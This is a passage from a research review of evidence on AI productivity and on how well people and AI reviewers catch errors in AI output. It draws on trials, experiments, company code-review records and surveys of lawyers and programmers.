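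Lijo found no better measure of errors in METR's data. The trial therefore gives clearer evidence of how long the work took than of whether the finished code met the issue's requirements. The AI tools dated from early 2025, more than a year and a half before October 2026.

### Why METR's data support several figures

Lijo reproduced METR's result from the public data and then calculated the slowdown in other ways. METR's 19% comes from the *geometric mean*, which averages proportional changes. If three issues would each take 100 minutes without AI, and they take 50, 100 and 200 with it, the geometric mean shows no change because the halving and the doubling cancel out. But the total, which a manager paying for the developers' time would care about, rises from 300 minutes to 350, an increase of 17%.

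Lijo also did each calculation with and without adjusting for the developers' forecasts of how long each issue would take. The developers made these forecasts before METR decided on which issues they could use AI. By chance, the forecast times were 9% longer on average for the issues where they could use it.

| Measure | Extra time with AI, adjusted for forecasts | Extra time with AI, unadjusted |
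|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 19% | 23% |
| Total time | 24% | 34% |

The adjusted figures are fairer because they allow for that difference in difficulty. The 19% and 24% figures both correctly describe the same trial. They differ mainly because times varied more when developers could use AI, as in the example.

The trial had only 16 developers, so neither figure is precise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Lijo's interval, calculated with a method suited to small groups, runs from just below zero to 42%. The trial is fairly strong evidence that AI did not save these developers much time on average, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

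An average also does not show how often AI helped. Suppose three issues take one, two and three hours without AI, and three similar issues take one, two and three hours with it. AI may have made no difference to any of them. Or it may have cut a two-hour issue to one hour and a three-hour issue to two, but lengthened a one-hour issue to three, helping on two of the three. The recorded times would be the same in both cases. Since METR's developers did each issue only once, Lijo can establish only that AI helped on between 3% and 82% of the issues.

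How often AI helped matters to a team deciding when to use it. If it helped on 80% of issues and caused long delays on the rest, the team could benefit greatly by learning to recognise the bad cases, but if it helped on only 3%, the team should mostly work without it. METR's trial cannot distinguish these possibilities. Asking different developers to complete the same issue, some with AI and some without, would provide better evidence, but few projects would pay for the same work twice.

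### METR's follow-up

In 2026, METR published results from a follow-up that used work from late 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial completed issues in 18% less time with AI by the geometric mean and 25% less by total time. That is a large change from the earlier slowdown, and better tools and more practice may have made these developers faster.

But only nine developers returned, and METR warned that selection could have affected the results, meaning that the people or tasks in the study may have differed from those left out in a way that changed the answer. For example, developers who now depend on AI may refuse to join a trial that forbids it on half the issues, and if they gain the most from AI, the trial underestimates the benefit. The trial overestimates the benefit if developers who got little from AI were less interested in returning. Lijo draws no conclusion about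 AI's effect from the follow-up, which cannot provide a reliable figure for programmers using 2026 models.

Lijo calculates that a trial the size of METR's first one can reliably detect only changes of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% slowdown would require a much larger trial, with about 1,350 issues and, at the same number of issues per developer, almost 90 developers. By the time it finished, the developers would probably be using different models.

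### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

The clearest trial evidence that AI can save time by letting errors through comes from management consulting. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which first appeared in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group two kinds of task. On tasks that GPT-4 handled well, consultants with AI worked 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting but that they expected GPT-4 to handle badly. According to Choi and colleagues, consultants had to combine figures with information from interviews. Lijo gives the results for this task.

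| Group | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

Combined, the groups with AI were correct about 19 percentage points less often than people without it. Those who also received advice on writing prompts were the fastest and the least accurate, so the advice did not teach them when to distrust the answer. By Lijo's break-even measure, AI was worth using on this task only if dealing with a wrong answer later took less than about 48 minutes.

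The recorded times included any checking the consultants chose to do, but nobody else reviewed their answers before grading. Graders marked each answer right or wrong. They would have marked an answer to a different question wrong, but the grades don't show how many errors were of that kind. For instance, a consultant who relied only on the figures might have reached a wrong answer by reasoning correctly from incomplete information.

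GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might solve this task. The result still matters for tasks that current models get wrong, because the consultants had no obvious sign that they had moved from a suitable task to an unsuitable one. The trial cannot be used to estimate how common such tasks are, since the researchers deliberately chose one.

AI does not always lead people to check less. Lijo also cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning. They may have used the extra time to compare the AI's suggestions with their own, though the time and the score alone don't show that.

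Choi and colleagues report that the consultants who performed badly with AI tended to adopt its output blindly and question it less. That fits over-trust, but Lijo notes that people might also check very little because a wrong answer in an experiment has almost no consequences for them. Some may instead have read the answer carefully and found it convincing. Lijo suggests testing the first two explanations by changing the stakes or telling participants how often the model is wrong on the task. If the consultants checked more once they knew the true error rate, over-trust would be the likelier cause.

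## Experiments on whether reviewers notice errors

The consultants who gave wrong answers with AI may have looked for errors and missed them, or may never have looked. Researchers can tell these explanations apart if they know where the errors are and record what reviewers do about them. Researchers usually plant the errors themselves, by changing a figure in a correct draft or by instructing an AI system to give a wrong answer. They can then calculate a *detection rate*, the share of errors that reviewers catch.

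Most of these experiments use puzzles or short factual tasks because the researchers have to be certain of the correct answer. The participants are rarely lawyers or programmers.

### Over-reliance and the cost of checking

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people often do this because checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Someone with an AI answer can accept it, verify it, or ignore it and do the task alone. If an explanation makes verifying much easier than the alternatives, more people should verify.

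Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by asking online participants which of a maze's four exits was the true one. An AI system suggested an answer, which was wrong for 20% of the mazes, about the same error rate as people working alone in pilot tests. The mazes ranged from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of turns. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

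A highlighted route saves little effort on a small maze, which a person can solve almost at a glance. On a large maze, tracing the route is much quicker than searching for the exit, so the explanation should help more. A list of turns should help less than a highlighted route, because the participant has to work out where each turn falls on the maze. Lijo summarises the results as showing that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. Most participants had little at stake compared with a lawyer who signs a court filing, because they received $4 for about 20 minutes' work however many mazes they got right.

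None of the planted errors involved answering the wrong question. In a maze, the equivalent would be a route that crossed no walls but began at the wrong entrance. A participant checking for crossed walls would find nothing wrong with it.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the maze results to explain why AI explanations often fail to help. A person and an AI system together seldom did better than either alone, though researchers had hoped they would. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and judge whether each explanation let people verify the AI's answer.

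| Explanation let people verify the answer | Number of tasks | Tasks where person and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people also beat both when they saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. Most of the unsuccessful explanations described how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced its judgment that a product review was fake. The successful ones gave people something to check, such as a route through a maze or a passage from a trusted source that answered a factual question.

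The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and only five tasks are in the successful group. They also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the AI gives.

If they are right, a link to the relevant clause would help a legal reviewer more than an account of how the AI interpreted the contract. The highlighting that helped law students review debt-collection cases also pointed them to the relevant text. But a passage from the California statute would only have confirmed an answer that was no use to the Florida company.

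Some checks can also confirm an answer but not refute it. Fok and Weld point out that finding that a proposed route goes through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no valid route. Similarly, a lawyer who finds that a citation doesn't support a claim still doesn't know whether the claim is false, and may have to redo the research to find out.

### The study of "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their participants answered seven reasoning puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

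In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer on about half of the puzzles and the obvious but wrong one on the rest, with a short explanation each time. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as detecting it, the detection rate was about 20%.

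That figure probably exaggerates how much the assistant misled people, because many would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. People without AI were right 45.8% of the time. People with access to the assistant were right 71.0% of the time when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, so wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with having no AI. If the assistant affected only the people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points.

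Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, which fits the theory of over-trust.

Unlike document reviewers, participants had no source to look up, so they could check an answer only by solving the puzzle. They also had no client. The assistant was wrong half the time, and few reviewers would keep using such a system. Shaw and Nave did not plant answers to different questions, although some of the obvious wrong answers come close. For example, ten cents would be the right price for the ball if the bat cost $1, and someone who misreads the puzzle that way may find the assistant's explanation convincing.

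### Whether time pressure tripled the effect

Abioye (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, an article on the Australian legal news site Lawyers Weekly, claims that time pressure "tripled the likelihood of cognitive surrender" in Shaw and Nave's study. The study's results do not support this figure, though the article reports most of the other main figures correctly. Abioye is a product lead at Mary Technology, which sells AI tools for litigation.

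In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no time limit. A third experiment, with 450 participants, tested whether rewards and feedback would help. The table shows how often participants followed the assistant when they consulted it.

| Condition | Followed a correct answer | Followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
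| 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| No reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

People with a time limit followed wrong answers slightly less often than people without one. A rate of 74.6% could not have tripled, and tripled odds would have raised it to about 90%. Time pressure also had no statistically significant effect on how well people distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Participants who opened the chat did have three times the odds of solving a puzzle when the assistant was right, but Abioye does not explain where the claim of a tripling comes from.

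Time pressure lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on puzzles without the assistant, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles with it. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, so some of this fall may come from people who ran out of time. A hurried reviewer may well miss more errors, but this experiment gives no evidence that hurry makes people defer to AI more.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Immediate feedback would be hard to reproduce in legal work.

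The higher rejection rate also overstates how much motivation protected participants from wrong answers. Rewards and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% without AI, and from 30.7% to 45.5% when the assistant was wrong. A wrong assistant therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points among motivated participants and about 12 points among the others. The difference between these drops is uncertain because each person did only one puzzle without the assistant, but there is no sign that motivation made the drop smaller.

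### When errors become rare

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues described it in a 2005 paper on visual search, the task of finding a particular item in an image. For example, a baggage screener who almost never sees a weapon has to keep looking carefully through thousands of harmless bags.

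If the effect also applies to reviewing AI drafts, a more accurate system would make each remaining error harder to catch. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 drafts, 100 of them with an error, and reviewers catch 80%, so 20 errors escape. A better system produces only ten drafts with an error, but the reviewers have become used to finding nothing and catch half, so five escape. The client is still better off, but reviewers now catch five errors per thousand drafts instead of 80, and a manager who assumes they still catch 80% will expect only two to escape.

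Some of the decline could be sensible, because in Lijo's model a reviewer who expects fewer errors should spend less time looking for them. It would be more troubling if people overlooked rare errors even while reading the passages that contain them, because extra time would then help less.

*Flow-by-Flow* applies the idea to AI output, arguing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. It does not test this on lawyers or programmers, and Lijo cites the effect as a finding about human search, so it is best treated as a hypothesis for contracts and pull requests. It seems less likely to matter for a cite-checker who must open all ten authorities on a list than for a programmer who skims a long change for anything odd.

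Testing the effect on legal work would take a lot of reviewers' time. To encounter 30 errors, reviewers need to read 60 contracts if half of them contain an error, but 3,000 if only 1% do. At 20 minutes per contract, that is 20 hours of work compared with 1,000. Experiments with high error rates take much less time, but they may overestimate how well people review the output of a system that is usually right.

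### An AI reviewer checking company figures

Lijo tested how a reviewer's belief about the error rate affects checking, using one AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than people as the reviewer. Another AI model wrote one-page briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. The figures came from company filings made after the models' training data were collected, so the reviewer could not have memorised them.

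Lijo planted at most one wrong figure in each brief. The reviewer could check a brief only by looking up lines in the companies' financial statements, one at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes spent and each missed error as 10 hours lost. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

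In one part of the experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 defective briefs for each number. The reviewer corrected 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

In another part, the reviewer decided how much to check after Lijo told it the true error rate. In 96% of these reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. It usually checked nothing when the error rate was 2%, and always checked everything when the rate was 10% or more. Lijo's model also predicts more checking at higher error rates, but it predicts a gradual increase.

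The test of over-trust used 40 briefs, 30% of which contained an error. Lijo had the reviewer check them once with the true error rate, once after telling it the rate was 3%, and once with the 3% figure and an instruction to treat such claims as unverified.

| What Lijo told the reviewer | Change in lookups per brief | Briefs that still had a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, 30% | n/a | 0% |
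| False rate, 3% | 7.2 fewer | 22.5% |
| False rate, 3%, with a warning | 7.0 fewer | 17.5% |

The 22.5% is a share of all the briefs, most of which had no error. Of the 12 briefs with an error, the reviewer corrected all 12 when it was given the true rate, three when given the false rate, and five when given the false rate with the warning. Based on the times in its instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to 135 minutes of later losses.

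The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so every missed error was due to not looking. The warning did little to make the reviewer look. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, it described the 3% claim as unverified but checked nothing. Lijo cites a similar result for AI systems that review code, in which removing misleading background information restored their ability to find faults but warning them about it did not.

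The experiment supports the theory of over-trust for one AI model whose instructions stated the costs of checking and of errors. A person would not normally know these costs so precisely, and might check a few figures out of habit or miss an error while looking straight at it. The experiment also cannot test the low-prevalence effect, because at an error rate of 2% it happened to include no defective briefs.

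Lijo planted several kinds of error, including figures from an earlier period, figures for the year to date and figures for another company. Of the errors planted in any of these experiments, these are the closest to answers to the wrong question, because each figure can be genuine but belong to the wrong period or company. When the reviewer made between one and nine lookups, it caught 89% of the figures from another company and 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. A figure taken from another company appeared twice in the same brief, which gave the reviewer a clue. A brief that covered the wrong quarter throughout would have had figures consistent with each other and so no such clue.

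### Long drafts and padding

The experiments above did not vary the length of a document or code change while keeping the error the same, so they don't show how much less likely a programmer is to find a fault in a pull request of 1,000 lines than in one of 100. Lijo's fixed number of lookups suggests one reason to expect reviewers to miss more in longer work. Three lookups cover a third of the figures in a nine-figure brief, but only a sixth in one with 18.

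Padding may also hide an error. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that some incorrect answers about scientific papers included background or speculation that obscured the main mistake and made it harder to verify. Eight of the ten scientists in their test complained, unprompted, that answers were wordy, and several said this made the relevant information harder to find. Earlier in the project, an expert who asked for a paper's main technical proposition also received its justifications and impact.

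These are comments by experts and researchers, not measured detection rates. An experiment could measure the effect by planting the same error in a three-page memo and in a version padded to ten pages. It would also need to account for reading time. If both groups had 20 minutes, readers of the long version might miss the error only because they had less time per page.

### Accurate answers to another question

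Almost none of the errors planted in these experiments were answers to the wrong question. Researchers can plant a wrong figure by changing one number, and can check automatically whether a reviewer caught it. To plant an answer to the wrong question, they have to write a draft that is accurate and coherent but beside the point, then decide whether a reviewer's vague objection counts as noticing the error. Participants also usually have the question in front of them, which makes a mismatch easier to see than for a lawyer who has only the finished memo.

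The best evidence comes from errors that Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not plant. Each of their ten scientists wrote twelve questions for the AI system to answer. The study distinguished answers that were incorrect because the system misunderstood the question from answers to a related but different question. Without prompting, eight scientists pointed out incorrect answers based on a misunderstanding, but only one pointed out an answer to a different question. Two did so when using a checklist.

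One scientist asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, components that bend light, and received a description of their properties and uses. The scientist commented, "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked." Another scientist asked about experimental results and received an accurate account of the design goals.

These numbers do not show that scientists miss such answers more often than incorrect ones, since answers to a different question may have been rarer. Some were also counted in other categories. One scientist described answers that restated the paper correctly "but did not answer the question", and the study counted this as a missing main point. Still, these scientists had unusually good chances of noticing a mismatch because they had written both the questions and the papers. A supervising lawyer who has never seen the client's email has less information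 for spotting one.

A direct test would give lawyers some memos that misstate a rule and others that accurately describe the wrong state's law, then compare how many of each they catch in the same amount of time. Showing only half of the lawyers the client's original request would measure how much seeing it affects their chance of noticing the wrong state.

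## Company records and surveys of review

Software companies keep records of code review as a by-product of ordinary work. For each pull request, the records usually show who reviewed it, whether the reviewer commented, how long approval took and whether anyone later undid the change. But nobody planted errors in this code, so researchers can't calculate a detection rate from the records.

### A company that doubled its output

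*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked several hundred engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The company did not limit the use of its AI coding tools.

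The company approached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence of how much.

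The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The average reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled, and the way the company reviewed code changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
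| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't show the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later had about 310. The number that people commented on rose from roughly 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review at all rose from about 11 to about 99.

Careful human review didn't get faster. Among merged pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before volume rose, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through this kind of review, and late in the period it began to approve some automatically. That is one way to deal with the shortage of review time that *Flow-by-Flow* describes. The company's records don't show whether the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught.

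Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments. They didn't go through more rounds of revision. The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, so unrecorded differences in difficulty could partly explain these results.

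### Why a flat revert rate does not prove equal quality

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at this company, whereas one might expect a rise if reviewers had started to let many more faults through. The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%, though He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat.

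A programmer reverts a change only after noticing a problem, tracing it to that change and deciding to undo it instead of writing a correction. The online shop's faulty repair might never be reverted, because it also removed the warning that would lead someone back to the code. If the manager later noticed the lost orders, a programmer might add a second repair, and the records would contain two successful pull requests and no revert.

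The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays the same. A 2% revert rate means 20 reverts a month at 1,000 changes and 62 at 3,100. In the company's data, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

In the study, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the figure doesn't measure whether anyone later undid the AI's work. Programmers may have little need of AI to undo a change, which could explain the difference.

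The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. These could have fixed old faults that developers finally had time for, or new faults in AI-written code. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, which would have helped to distinguish the two. They found that developers opened a bug fix in the same repository slightly more often in the week after merging one of their AI-written pull requests than after merging other pull requests. But developers also opened new features more often, by nearly the same amount, so they may just have been busier. This comparison leaves out fixes that colleagues wrote or that came after the first week.

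He and colleagues conclude that the evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out other drawbacks. That seems right, because a company whose code had started to fail badly would probably have had to revert more of it.

### What happened to 3.52 million code changes

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger company from April 2025 to April 2026. The researchers don't name the company, but their affiliation is Google. The company's tools recorded which code came from AI as programmers worked, so the researchers didn't have to guess from the finished text. Over the year, AI's share of new code in the main programming languages rose from 29% to 69%.

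LeadDev's news report on the study, *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), opens with the 3.52 million changes and then gives the figures on review. The review figures come only from changes in C++, a language programmers often choose for software that needs to run fast.

| Measure | AI-generated C++ relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Comments that the author had to resolve before submitting (blocking threads) | 1.92 times |
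| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Failed builds | about 1.3 times |
| Reverts | about 0.9 times |

The comparisons don't adjust for the size of the change. The median AI-generated change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for human-written ones, and a change 2.7 times as long would normally attract more comments whoever wrote it. Dividing the ratio of comments, 1.39, by 2.7 suggests that AI code received about half as many comments per line. This estimate is rough because it divides a ratio of comments by a ratio of medians, but it shows how a reviewer can work harder on each AI change and still give each line less attention.

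Tran and colleagues also used static analysis, in which programs look for known problems in code without running it. The results give some idea of what got past review. AI-generated code had slightly fewer warnings about correctness and safety than human-written code, but 23% more about inefficiency. It used about twice as many loops and relied less on the company's optimised shared code. Over the year, use of computing power grew about 5% more for functions mostly written by AI than for human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more.

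Such code can pass every test and do what the programmer asked but still run inefficiently. Tran and colleagues found no clear relationship between the amount of inefficient code in a change and the length of its review or the number of rounds. They conclude that reviewers struggle to catch inefficient code however long they look. But reviewers may spend longer on complicated changes, which may also be more likely to contain inefficiencies, and that could hide a benefit from more review.

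### Fewer comments per line

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. It reports how many comments people attached to particular lines, per thousand lines changed, in merged pull requests that a human had reviewed. By June 2026 this rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

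The second group probably contains a lot of AI-written code too, because the researchers identified AI use from traces such as a coding tool's signature, but many tools leave none. They found traces in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, so the share that used AI was at least that high.

Over the same period, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted grew by a median of 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the comment rate would have fallen to 35% of its old level, which is close to what happened. The match may be partly luck, because the two figures cover somewhat different groups of pull requests. But a steady number of comments is also consistent with the results from the company that doubled its output, where the typical reviewer's number of reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

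The fall doesn't necessarily mean that review got worse. Reviewers may have little to say about long stretches of routine code, and the line counts include automatically generated files. Bodkin and colleagues say the fall suggests reduced attention, and they use it to argue for their own proposal, audits in which developers explain their work to an independent examiner.

Recorded review also held up better in these projects than at the company. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. For accounts that submitted hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the figure fell below 30%. A review counts even if the reviewer writes nothing, so coverage can stay the same while reviewers read less.

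Studies disagree about whether AI-generated code needs more rounds of review. Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code, according to a summary in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Tran and colleagues found 24% more rounds before any adjustment, while He and colleagues found no difference after adjusting for author, month and size. Differences in size could explain part of the disagreement. Extra rounds are also hard to interpret, because reviewers may ask for more revisions when AI can make them in minutes.

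*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. A company that counts only pull requests would miss this gap between coding activity and released software. Review could be holding releases back, but so could testing or a shortage of features worth releasing.

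### What lawyers fear about checking

Legal news sites have reported that two thirds of lawyers think checking AI output costs more than it saves. The figure comes from a survey of 850 senior legal professionals in the US, the UK, Australia and the Middle East, half of them in companies and half in private practice. Morae, which sells legal technology and consulting, commissioned the survey.

One finding from a Morae survey was stated more strongly as it was repeated. The list of findings in Morae's *Only 33% of Legal Professionals Trust the Results of AI-Assisted Legal Work* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents are "concerned" that the cost of human verification "might outweigh" the benefits. *The Intelligence Gap* (Chappell, 2026), Morae's summary of the same survey, says they "fear" that it does. Global Legal Post's *Majority of legal professionals say AI verification costs outweigh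 AI benefits* says they "believe" that it does. Maldonado's *67% of lawyers admit that verifying AI costs more than it saves* says they believe the cost already exceeds the benefits.

The published results show that many lawyers consider it possible that the net value of AI in legal work is often negligible, as Yuvaraj claims. They can't support the claim itself, because they contain no hours or costs, and a lawyer can worry that checking might take too much time or money without believing that it does. Experienced programmers in METR's trial misjudged whether AI had saved them time, and lawyers may misjudge it too, in either direction.

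Global Legal Post reports that 41% of respondents check all AI output and 48% check sensitive output. These add up to 89%, the same share that Morae gives for people who believe a human should check AI-generated legal work before use. Respondents may therefore have been asked what people should do, in which case the two smaller figures don't measure how many lawyers actually check everything.

Almost half of respondents (48%) said that people always or often make material changes to AI output before using it, which means many reviewers are finding something to correct. Fewer than one in four felt equipped to evaluate what they might be missing. For example, a lawyer can correct a misquoted clause and still not notice that the memo leaves out the client's main question.

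Morae attributes the problem to disorganised data and weak governance, and recommends "Unified Legal Intelligence", which it sells. This gives the company a reason to emphasise the burden of checking and to blame something its products can fix, though it doesn't make the answers false.

Other legal surveys also measure attitudes. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports that the share of lawyers concerned about inaccurate AI output rose from 57% in early 2024 to 83%. LexisNexis sells AI research tools with links to sources, so it benefits if lawyers worry about tools without such links. Concern may have risen because lawyers have found more errors, or only because they have read more news about lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings.

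*Legal AI Access at 83%, But Trust Issues Remain* (Artificial Lawyer, 2026) describes another survey, in which 22.1% of respondents reported high trust in AI output. Teams with high trust were three times as likely to report a positive return on their spending. Artificial Lawyer suggests that trust leads to regular use, which produces the return. Over-trust could also explain the result, because these teams would see the time they save immediately but might not connect later errors with the tool. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out that the teams had better tools.

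### What programmers say about review

In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026), 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% said they always checked it. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that developers are careless, since few programmers would fully trust anyone's code, and someone who doesn't always check may still check nearly everything that matters. The survey also covers what developers say they do, whereas the company records show what a second person did after a developer submitted the work. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if readers conclude that they need automated checks.

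Rahman and colleagues, who have no such product to sell, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. Respondents were willing to spend time on an AI-written pull request if its scope was limited, its author explained why the project needed it, and someone had tested it beyond the project's automatic checks. They also wanted the author to answer questions and someone to take responsibility for the code after merging. When these things are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, a burden that Rahman and colleagues call *reviewability debt*.

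A correct change can still carry this debt. Suppose a pull request makes a website remember its visitors' language, and the code works. If the author doesn't say which complaint led to the change, the reviewer has to find the complaint before judging whether the change answers it. An accurate explanation of purpose therefore makes it much easier to check whether the change addresses the right problem. The survey relied on hypothetical situations and self-reported behaviour, so it can't show how often reviewers insist on such explanations.

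Programmers make similar complaints online. Baltes and colleagues analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about low-quality AI content. One of the three main themes was friction over review, with contributors saving time by making more work for reviewers. People who write about "AI slop" are likely to be annoyed by it, so the posts describe the problem but don't show how common it is.

Afroz and colleagues combined interviews and a survey of 229 open-source practitioners with records from 294 repositories. They estimate that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. This suggests either that maintainers have become more selective about these contributors' work or that the work has got worse.

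Some programmers say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", said there was no real choice but to ask one AI system to read another's output. OpenAI develops such systems, so these researchers' habits may be well ahead of most programmers'.

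### Where the records and surveys disagree

Company records and surveys both show that AI has put pressure on reviewers, but they are less consistent about how people respond. Most respondents say they don't fully trust AI, and most lawyers in Morae's survey want a human to check its work. Yet at the company that doubled its output, nearly a third of pull requests ended up with no human review, and about half had only an approval without a comment. With twice as many pull requests per reviewer, it's more likely that some reviewers skimmed the code, though one who approved it without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong.

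The company records and the surveys also seem to conflict on whether AI is worth using. Many lawyers worry that checking could use up the time saved, while the company's developers produced much more even though their work had to be reviewed. Different kinds of work may explain part of this, since programmers can run tests and lawyers usually can't. But He and colleagues deliberately counted the move to automated review as part of AI's effect on output, so their figure of 1.46 is not the gain a company would get if people kept reviewing as thoroughly as before. Some of the measured gain may come from the company doing less checking.

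Neither company records nor surveys measure how many answers to the wrong question pass review. The comments, failed builds and reverts in company records all depend on a person or a tool detecting a problem. Survey respondents can report only the errors they noticed, and they can easily remember an accurate answer to the wrong question as a success.

A software company could link its pull requests to the issues they were meant to solve, then count how often someone reopened an issue or submitted a second fix for the same complaint. It could compare these counts for AI-written changes and others of similar size. The counts would miss users who gave up without complaining, but they would have helped show whether the extra bug fixes at the company that doubled its output were repairs to recent AI work.

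### Why law has fewer records

Programmers review code on platforms that store every version, comment and approval with the time and the person's name. Researchers can therefore study reviews years later without relying on anyone's memory. At a law firm, a partner may check an associate's memo on paper, discuss it by phone and send back a marked-up copy. The time sheet might record two hours of review, but not which citations the partner opened or whether AI wrote the first draft.

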